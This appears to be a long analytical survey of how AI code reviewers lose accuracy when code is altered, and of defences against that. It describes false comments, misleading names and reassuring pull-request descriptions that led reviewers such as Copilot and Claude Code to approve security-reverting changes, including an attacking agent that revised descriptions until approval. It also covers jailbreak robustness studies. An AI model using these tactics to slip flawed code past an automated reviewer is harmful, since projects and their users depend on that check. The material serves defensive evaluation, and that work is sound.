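Model size and age don't seem to explain the gap between standard and reasoning models in the share of their score lost in the Juliet test. The standard group includes three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-3.5, which is much older than the reasoning models. With only DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the standard group, it still loses 61% of its score with the basic prompt. The standard and reasoning models also differ in training, and no selection from the tested models can remove that difference.

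The standard models also had to state a root cause, so they weren't purely direct classifiers, and any that wrote the cause before the verdict did some reasoning in their output. The comparison is therefore between models trained to write long traces and models that wrote at least a short explanation.

Measuring the drop in detection rate in percentage points makes a weak reviewer look more robust than it is, because it has few detections to lose. Measuring the share of detections lost makes it look less robust than it is, because some of those few detections were probably luck.

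Editing the code can also change how much a model reasons. In one test, Lam and colleagues gradually added more false comments to the CRUXEval functions. QwQ-32B's average trace grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens, while the average for Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them, fell from 295 to 275. The researchers suggest that prompted models sometimes jump to a conclusion without analysing the code enough. A study that records only "reasoning on" would treat these two responses as the same condition.

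Finally, models often run inside a larger tool that supplies instructions and decides what they can read. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested four models as agents that repair software after an automatic rewrite of the surrounding code. On a standard set of repair tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models with one tool but the most brittle with another. If the tool can reverse a ranking of models, a comparison between two reviewing products is weak evidence about their reasoning.

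### An experiment that could settle it

The cleanest test would use one model with a reasoning switch. It would review the same flawed functions in four conditions: original and altered, each with reasoning off and on. If $p$ is the detection rate in each condition, the effect of reasoning on the loss is

$$D = (p_{\text{off, original}} - p_{\text{off, altered}}) - (p_{\text{on, original}} - p_{\text{on, altered}})$$

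A positive $D$ means that reasoning reduced the loss in points. Because of floor effects, the researchers would have to publish all four rates so that readers could also calculate shares and odds. They would also need repaired versions of the functions, because otherwise a model that simply became more likely to answer "vulnerable" would look robust.

Such a test needs many runs, because $D$ combines the noise of four measurements. Suppose the detection rate is near 80% in every condition, with $n$ functions and $r$ runs of each. Random variation between runs alone can then give $D$ a 95% margin of about

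$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n\,r}}$$

The margin is 22 points for 50 functions run once, which is roughly the size of the Juliet test. For 500 functions, it is 7 points with one run of each and 3 points with five. A 5-point effect in either direction would matter to anyone choosing a reviewer, but none of the six studies could reliably have detected one in a single model.

Even comparing the same model with thinking mode on and off doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasoning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' stored memory, points out that turning thinking on also changes the model's output format, its token budget and when it stops. Repetition also matters, because in the same study one attack with thinking off failed 40 times out of 40 in April but succeeded every time in June, under what seem to be the same conditions.

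A researcher could separate some of these effects by testing several levels of effort. If the length of the reasoning matters, the loss should change steadily from one level to the next.

### Tests on models from 2026

The closest study to this design is *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which varied the reasoning effort of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on original and altered code. The model ran in OpenAI's Codex tool and had to produce an input that would crash a program with a known flaw but not its repaired version. This is harder than giving a verdict, and the model gets no credit for a vague suspicion.

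The researchers took their edits from the history of real projects. They used a language model to identify recurring changes, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had another agent apply 21 kinds of change to the test programs. To check the edits, they rebuilt each program, ran its tests and confirmed that the original crashing input still crashed it. Averaged over the 21 kinds of change, the success rate of the agent being tested fell from 63.3% to 36.8%.

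Without reasoning, the agent solved 20% of the original tasks. It solved 63.3% at high effort and 58.3% at maximum effort. The drop probably occurred because longer reasoning used up a fixed budget of $2 per task. On code altered with six of the most harmful edits, its best result was 33.2%, at maximum effort.

At maximum reasoning effort, the agent lost 25.1 points to the edits, which is more than its entire score on unaltered tasks without reasoning. Yet it solved more altered tasks with full reasoning than unaltered tasks with none, so reasoning is still worth turning on to find crashes. It is unclear whether reasoning lowers the share of the score lost to the edits, because Zhu and colleagues give no figure in their text for altered code with reasoning off.

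More effort did not restore the agent's original performance. In other runs of the same six edits, the gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points whether the researchers averaged one run per task or nine, so luck in individual runs doesn't explain it. In a smaller set of trajectories, four out of five failures ended with the agent submitting an input that didn't work, and failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. The agent had usually stopped on a wrong answer before its budget ran out.

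The choice of tasks weakens both comparisons. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved at extra-high effort on the original code. This favours high effort over none. It also favours the original code, because an edit that made tasks easier or harder at random would still lower the score on tasks chosen for being easy in their original form. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only about 20 tasks, so running each task nine times reduces the noise from variation between runs but not the noise from having so few tasks.

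The fall wasn't limited to one model. Across six combinations of model and tool, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, average success dropped from 32.8% to 20.4%. A few edits helped in the three combinations that used Claude Code. One edit raised Opus 5's success rate from 26.7% to 30.0%.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested real review verdicts, but on unaltered code and for correctness instead of security. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. By the researchers' corrected labels, 55 of the changes were wrong. The benchmark's own tests missed nearly all of these, and stricter tests caught them.

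| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at every level, so it hadn't simply become stricter. At low effort it sometimes skipped thinking altogether, and it accepted all 18 of the changes it reviewed that way, six of which were wrong. A direct answer from this reviewer was always an approval. (The model may have skipped thinking on changes that looked simple, so this doesn't prove that the lack of thinking caused the approvals.)

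There are two good reasons to be cautious about the apparent gain from higher reasoning effort. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may require something that wasn't in the original request, and without those cases none of the three models shows a statistically clear gain from low to high effort. Two of the three researchers also work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has AI review each change before it is accepted.

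Shen and colleagues also repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and the verdict never flipped, which is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 16%. They did not repeat any low-effort reviews, so the study does not show whether more reasoning made the verdicts steadier.

### Evidence from outside code review

In January 2025, OpenAI published evidence that reasoning protects a model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models while varying how much computation the models used for reasoning. More reasoning improved robustness across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, but they also reported important exceptions.

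Later work narrowed the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models but reported that it reversed when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning. This matters when deciding whether a code review tool should post its full reasoning trace on a pull request from a stranger. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy even without an attack.

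*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and that models which are already robust gain more from it. The results on code don't fit this well. Commits from public projects should be familiar to these models, yet extra reasoning effort did little to help GPT-5.6 Sol with edits modelled on them. In *CodeCrash*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the least robust models when it answered directly, but it gained the most from writing out its reasoning, which cut its average loss from 31% of its original accuracy to 7%.

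Several studies compare reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested three such pairs with 35 kinds of hostile prompt. The attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. But nearly half of the 35 were variants of one role-playing trick. If each of the seven categories of attack counts equally, the averages become 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, so the reasoning models do slightly worse.

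The differences by category were much larger than the average difference. One automated attack succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 3.7% of the time and against DeepSeek-R1 81.5% of the time. In the Llama pair, however, the reasoning model did better against the same attack. The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning. The two Llama models, for instance, have 70 billion and 49 billion parameters.

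*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) avoids that problem by switching thinking on and off in Qwen3 models of four sizes. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase for the largest model fell just short of statistical significance. The task was to refuse harmful requests, which isn't much like looking for a flaw.

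Detecting hostile prompts is closer to code review, because the model reads a text and labels it. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested had a higher F1 without thinking. But the thinking was brief, limited to 1,024 tokens for some models and set to low effort for others. The researchers also measured the detectors' overall performance, not how much editing a prompt changed their verdicts.

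*SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) measured how alterations affected five audio models that labelled voice recordings as real or fake, with and without written reasoning. The table gives the success rates of attacks that changed the sound, for example by adding background noise, and attacks that changed the spoken text.

| Model | Sound, direct | Sound, reasoning | Text, direct | Text, reasoning |
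|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.6% | 46.3% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 36.6% | 45.7% | 82.8% | 31.5% |
| Granite Speech | 34.4% | 49.7% | 94.3% | 51.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 40.7% | 46.1% | 31.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3n | 30.6% | 49.1% | 54.9% | 82.8% |

Reasoning made all five models easier to fool with altered sound. With altered text it helped three and hurt two, and the average difference wasn't statistically significant. (The paper states in one place that reasoning lowered this average and in another that it raised it. The table supports the first.)

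In the text experiment, reasoning raised accuracy on unaltered recordings by 31 to 48 points in the three models it appeared to make more robust, and by less than 4 in the other two, one of which got worse. The apparent gain in robustness may therefore be mostly a gain in competence. The researchers also used AI-written examples to teach the models to reason, so these traces may be poorer than those of a model trained on problems with checkable answers.

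A false comment in code works by sounding credible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested something similar with written sources, measuring how much a plausible account of a source's methods increased the source's influence on a model. When no other source agreed, reasoning raised this effect from 0.11 to 0.24 on the study's scale for Qwen3 32B, but changed it by 0.05 or less in either direction for three Claude 4.5 models. Reasoning did not make any of the four models better at noticing impossible statistics. The researchers conclude that reasoning neither causes nor corrects the weakness.

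### The best argument for each side

The case against reasoning is that an attacker needs only one flaw to get through, however well the reviewer does on average, and a reasoning trace gives misleading text more places to take effect. A longer trace doesn't reliably repair the damage. In *CodeCrash*, for example, o3-mini lost more accuracy to false hints at high reasoning effort than at low.

When a reasoning reviewer is misled, its explanation may also make the wrong verdict more convincing. When Nguyen and colleagues altered the spoken text, the models' explanations stayed nearly as consistent with their verdicts as before, even though many of the verdicts were now wrong. A developer who reads a coherent argument that a function is safe has less reason to look again than one who sees only the word "safe".

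The case for reasoning is that a project needs a reviewer that finds flaws in the code it receives, altered or not. A reviewer that catches 75 flaws in the original code and 45 after an edit loses more detections than one that goes from 40 to 15, but it still protects the project better. In *CodeCrash*, writing out reasoning steps raised accuracy on altered code, and all 17 models except Gemini 1.5 Flash also lost a smaller share of their accuracy to the edits. GPT-5.6 Sol and the reasoning models in the Juliet test did better on altered code than the alternatives did on the original.

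This second argument has the better evidence because it rests on tests with code, two of which compared a model with itself. Much of the evidence for the first comes from voice recordings, hostile prompts and puzzles about return values. But the second argument is about how often a reviewer is right. Even if it is correct, it gives a team no reason to expect the same verdict after someone renames a variable. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, renaming alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 63.3% to 23.3%.

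## What makes a reviewer's verdict steadier

A team that wants steadier verdicts can repeat the review, change what the model reads, or constrain how it reasons. The team also has to check each remedy for false alarms, because a reviewer that flags everything always gives the same verdict.

### Repeating the review

A team can run the reviewer five times on the same code and take the majority verdict. If each run flags the code with probability $p$, the majority flags it with probability

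$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

Alternatively, the team can flag the code if any of the five runs does, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^5$.

| One run | Majority of five | Any of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

A majority vote over several runs returns the model's usual verdict more often than a single run does, whether the model usually catches the flaw or usually misses it. If a single run catches the flaw with probability 0.9, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, and two votes of five runs each disagree less than 2% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, voting only reduces disagreement from 48% to 43%.

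Voting can also magnify the effect of an edit. If a rename lowers each run's chance of detecting a bug from 0.9 to 0.8, a majority vote of five runs shrinks the loss from 10 percentage points to 5. But if the rename lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.4, voting increases the loss from 20 points to 37, because the majority is now more likely to miss the bug than to detect it. All five runs read the same misleading name, so voting can't correct an error that the name makes likely.

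Flagging code whenever any run reports a flaw catches more flaws than a majority vote but raises many more false alarms. Suppose a codebase has 10 flawed functions and 990 sound ones, and each run flags a flawed function with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.1. On average, a single run finds 6 flaws and raises 99 false alarms. A majority vote over five independent runs finds about 7 flaws and raises about 8 false alarms. Flagging every function that at least one of the five runs flags finds nearly all 10 flaws but raises about 405 false alarms.

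These figures hold only if the false alarms are random. If the model flagged the same 99 sound functions every time, neither rule would change the number of false alarms. Real reviewers make both random and repeated mistakes. In the test by Tal and colleagues, a vote would have removed the many findings that appeared in only one run, but not the SQL injection that the models wrongly reported every time.

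A majority vote is a poor choice for flaws that a model rarely finds. o3 found Heelan's kernel flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, a majority vote over five runs would report the flaw less than 1% of the time, while a rule that reports a flaw found in any of the five runs would report it 34% of the time.

Voting helps against an attacker who keeps resubmitting flawed code until the reviewer misses it by chance. If each review has a 5% chance of a miss, a majority vote of five reviews cuts the chance of at least one miss in 20 tries from 64% to about 2%. Five reviews take five times the computation, and at Anthropic's average prices they would cost $75 to $125 per pull request.

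### Removing comments, warning about them and adding hints

Changing the input can remove a misleading cue before the model reads it. Thornton tested four such defences on programs with false comments, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek Chat and Perplexity Sonar Pro:

- removing all comments
- reviewing the code once with comments and once without, and keeping every finding from either pass
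- searching the comments for suspicious phrases with about 30 text patterns, and warning the model about any matches
- running a conventional static analysis tool first and asking the model to verify its findings

The table gives the published detection rates and how many of the 57 earlier misses each defence recovered. The other two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Defence | Detection | Missed, of 1,160 | Recovered, of 57 | Newly missed |
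|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 93.2% | 79 | 17 | 39 |
| Two passes | 96.1% | 45 | 20 | 8 |
| Comment warnings | 95.1% | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Static-analysis hints | 96.9% | 36 | 27 | 6 |

Oddly, the comment warnings recovered none of the 57 misses, even though detection in the paper rose from 92.5% without a defence to 95.1% with the warnings.

Most of that rise probably comes from comparing different sets of programs. The 92.5% covers only the main attack version of the 100 programs, where these four models together missed about 27 flaws, so the 57 misses must come from a larger set. The defence percentages fit 290 cases per model, which is the total if each model reviewed 100 programs with the main false comments, 100 with subtler misleading ones, and the first 30 programs with each of the three elaborate kinds. Those 30 programs were unusually easy, so including them three more times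 raises the average.

The match between the two counts of 57 is also suspicious. If the warnings recovered no misses and still left 57, the models must have missed the same 57 flaws both times, without a single flip in 1,160 cases. Repeated runs vary more than that. In the two-pass test, the models missed eight flaws that they had apparently found before. A second pass can't remove a finding from the first, so the pass with comments must have given different results this time. Thornton may have reused the same responses for the baseline and the warnings. Thornton doesn't explain the match, and the data aren't enough to tell whether the warnings work.

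If 95.1% is the fair baseline, the hints added less than two points rather than more than four, and the second pass added one. Removing comments lowered the score by nearly two points.

Thornton concludes that removing comments hurts weaker models, because DeepSeek Chat's detection fell from 93% to 89%. But removing the comments restores the bare program, and DeepSeek's results on the bare and commented versions hadn't differed significantly in the main experiment. The 39 new misses in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the versions of a program are identical once the comments are gone, so one difficult program can count as up to five misses.

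Removing comments can help only if the comments were doing harm, and these did almost none. *Trusting the Tool* reports that in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's adaptive test, where comments did a great deal of harm, isolating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

Instructions may still have some effect. Thornton also tried a prompt that told the five commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted. The false comments then caused 4 new misses instead of 14. With a prompt that required the models to list where data enters the program and where it ends up, then trace the paths between them, the comments caused 10. Thornton suggests that this fixed procedure made the models less likely to notice problems outside it, such as race conditions, where the outcome depends on the timing of two operations.

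The hints did best, but the test favoured them. Static analysis could detect all 100 flaws, so the tool's own reports would have scored 100% without a language model. The hint also supplies the keyword that Thornton used for scoring, so a model could get credit even for dismissing the hint. Still, 30 of the 57 misses remained. The models may have dismissed correct hints, or described the flaw in words that weren't on the keyword list.

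On real code, a static analysis tool misses some flaws, and the reviewer could mistake the absence of a warning for evidence that the code is safe. The title of *Trusting the Tool* refers to models' "asymmetric deference" to such evidence, and Shahriar and colleagues found that a note marking a function as safe made models less willing to flag it. A team that uses hints should therefore probably give the model only the tool's reports of flaws. The hints must also come from a source the contributor can't edit, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru's false comments included invented tool reports.

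This test, like Thornton's main experiment, used fixed comments and no sound programs, so it can't measure how the defences affect false alarms. A second pass can only add false alarms, since a finding from either pass counts. If each pass wrongly flags 10% of sound functions at random, the pair flags 19%. The second pass also doubles the number of model calls, while the hints need only one call and a run of the static analysis tool.

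### Hiding what the contributor wrote

A pull request's description is easier to remove than its code comments because it isn't part of the code. In the first version of their paper, Mitropoulos and colleagues tested removing the description from pull requests that undid known security fixes but had reassuring descriptions.

GitHub Copilot had approved or given unclear advice on 12 of 34 such requests. When the researchers asked again in a new session and told Copilot to ignore the title, description and commit messages and look only at the diff, it rejected all 12.

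Copilot might have rejected some of those 12 requests if the researchers had just repeated the original question, which they didn't try. But luck alone is unlikely to explain all 12 rejections. Copilot had rejected 65% of the requests the first time, and if each repeat had the same chance of rejection, it would reject all 12 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers did not retest the 22 requests that Copilot had already rejected, so the 100% recovery rate doesn't show that the instruction never turns a rejection into an approval.

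The paper's second test used Claude Code with the review instructions of ten real projects. An attacking agent could revise the description up to three times after reading the reviews, and Claude Code eventually approved 16 of 17 harmful changes. With the description removed, it rejected 11 of those 16. When also instructed to ignore the remaining metadata, it rejected four more. The paper's 94% rejection rate is 16 of 17 because it includes the one change that Claude Code had rejected all along.

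The last miss was a flaw that affected only unusual configurations. Claude Code approved the change containing it under every condition, so the change's description probably didn't cause the miss.

In two of the five cases where removing the description wasn't enough, the review praised a comment that the attacking agent had added to the code. The comment apparently still influenced the model after the description was removed. Some reviews mentioned the metadata even when the model was also told to ignore it. Deleting text is safer than telling the model to ignore it, at least where the reviewer doesn't need the text.

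The attacking agent adapted only to the undefended reviewer, by revising the description, which the researchers then deleted. An attacker who expected the deletion could put the same argument into comments, branch names or function names. Mitropoulos and colleagues describe a function called `sanitizeInput` that allows code injection, and suggest replacing names with neutral ones. That would remove `checked_len`, but it would also remove the helpful names that models relied on in *CodeCrash*.

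Here too, neither test measured false alarms. Every pull request in both tests reopened a security hole, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Hiding descriptions could easily cause false alarms, because developers sometimes remove a check for a good reason and explain it in the description. One compromise is to review the diff without the description, then show a human both the findings and the contributor's explanation. Mitropoulos and colleagues go further for untrusted contributors and suggest removing automated security review and relying more on people.

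### Training the model to cite its steps

The remaining remedies leave the input alone and target the reasoning. DAGVul, the method by which Lu and colleagues train a model to cite its earlier steps, gives the reasoning a fixed structure. A chain starts with facts copied from the code, such as the size of a buffer. Later steps draw inferences from those facts and name the kind of analysis they use. The chain has to end in a confirmed flaw or an argument that the existing checks make the code safe. (The name comes from "directed acyclic graph", a network of one-way links with no loops, which describes how the steps depend on each other.)

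Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write such chains for 8,157 samples of flawed and repaired code whose correct analysis they already knew. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on the chains, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = w_1 c + w_2 f$$

Here $c$ records whether the chain is complete, with every line of argument leading to a conclusion, and $f$ records whether the conclusion matches the known answer. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each part counts. Software checks completeness, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the conclusion.

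The test set had 114 samples, half flawed and half repaired, and the prompt didn't name the type of flaw. The published scores for Qwen3-8B, one of the models, are exact enough to recover the counts.

| Method | Flaws correctly explained, of 57 | False alarms | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no extra training | 44 | 33 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary traces | 49 | 46 | 64.5 |
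| Fine-tuning on linked chains | 32 | 12 | 63.4 |
| DAGVul without the completeness reward | 33 | 12 | 64.7 |
| DAGVul | 33 | 3 | 71.0 |

DAGVul raised 3 false alarms, compared with 33 for the step-by-step prompt, but it also found 11 fewer flaws. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed flaw is. The completeness reward seems to explain the last part of the reduction, from 12 false alarms to 3, which didn't reduce detections. That comparison rests on nine samples and apparently one training run of each version.

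Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 13.3% in F1 and a 24.79% reduction in the false-alarm rate across both models and all the methods they compared. When the prompt named the type of flaw, the Llama version scored 78.9, compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result of 76.1. Qwen's score of 77.5 under that prompt is less certain, because the published percentages are consistent with a count of only 76 of the 114 outputs. The researchers left out answers with no readable conclusion. Counting the 14 missing flawed samples as misses would lower the F1 to about 66.

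General-purpose coding agents that could look up the rest of the project did at least as well without DAGVul's training. When no flaw type was named, Claude Code scored 78.5 and Codex scored 81.4. Part of the problem DAGVul tries to fix may come from showing the model too little of the project.

Citing earlier steps also doesn't guarantee that they support the conclusion. In the `checked_len` trace, the model could cite the test `checked_len > 64` as evidence that the length is between 0 and 64. The citation would satisfy the rule, although the test sets no lower limit. The chain would at least make the gap easier to find. After training, 27% of Qwen's chains and 32% of Llama's still failed the completeness check.

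Lu and colleagues didn't test DAGVul against adaptive attacks or on altered code, although they had the 100 rewritten Juliet programs. The drop in false alarms is indirect evidence of steadier reasoning, because the model had to tell flawed code from very similar repaired code. We don't know whether it would also ignore a misleading name. Only people who can train the model can use the method, so it isn't available to customers of commercial reviewers.

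A more direct way to make a model robust would be to train it on the original and altered versions of the same code, with the same correct answer for both. Lu and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 had some training of this kind, because it explicitly identified the edits in the Juliet test. But when the prompt named the flaw type, the model also flagged almost all the rewritten programs that were sound. Training on altered code would need to include sound examples as well as flawed ones, or a model could learn to treat any strange-looking code as vulnerable.

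### Checking the reasoning against the source

VERA, the auditing system behind the structured records that Hu and colleagues collected, checks a model's reasoning after the model has finished. Its main example is the function with the stale comment. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key)
{
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
    if (!e)
        return;
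    cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
    }
}
```

`cache_remove` frees nothing, so the real flaw is the logging call's read of `e->name`.

VERA requires the model to list the relevant pointers and operations, then record the state of each pointer as the program runs: null, allocated or freed. The model in the example believed the comment, and its record went wrong as follows:

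| Model's record | Actual code | Check that finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| `cache_lookup` returns `e`, allocated | Correct | None needed |
| `cache_remove` changes `e` to freed | `e` is still allocated | Software finds no freeing operation; a model judge finds an unsupported assumption |
| Both calls to `free` are missing | They release `e->name` and `e` | Software compares the record with the source |
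| The read of `e->name` is missing | This is the real flaw | Software compares the record with the source |

The final verdict, "vulnerable", is correct and agrees with the record, but VERA reports major errors in the reasoning and identifies the entries that caused them. A language-model judge given the free-form explanation missed the mistake because the same comment misled it.

Six of VERA's eight checks rely mostly on software. When Hu and colleagues planted errors in records, these six rarely flagged the wrong part, with false-positive rates of at most 5%. DeepSeek-V3, judging the same records, had a false-positive rate of 38% on one check. The other two checks, one for outside assumptions and one for two pointers that refer to the same memory, use language models and are unreliable.

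Hu and colleagues also report that ordinary model judges missed 87% of the cases in which VERA found errors. That figure depends on VERA's findings being correct. The inputs also differed, because the ordinary judges read free-form explanations and VERA read structured records.

An audit doesn't steady a verdict unless someone acts on it. The obvious use is to discard verdicts with faulty reasoning, but the published error rates suggest that this wouldn't help. VERA's check for agreement between reasoning and verdict failed 64% of the correct verdicts and 59% of the incorrect ones. Suppose a reviewer is right 60% of the time and a team keeps only the verdicts that pass. The share of correct verdicts among those kept would be

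$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.36}{0.60 \times 0.36 + 0.40 \times 0.41} = 57\%$$

The team would have thrown away more than 60% of its verdicts and ended up slightly less accurate, because VERA finds errors behind most correct verdicts. That also makes the errors it found behind nearly all of the unanimous false alarms less informative.

Sending the errors back to the model seems more promising. In the example, the model would learn that `cache_remove` frees nothing and that it had overlooked two calls to `free`. Hu and colleagues suggest this correction loop but didn't test it, so its effect on false alarms is unknown. They also planted their errors in the records and left the code unchanged, so there are no figures for how VERA handles renaming or false comments, and no adaptive test.

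VERA currently covers five types of memory and resource flaw in C and C++. The `checked_len` overflow isn't among them, so to catch it the system would need rules for tracking the range of a number as well as the state of a pointer. With those rules, software could detect that nothing in the code sets a lower limit, whatever the variable is called.
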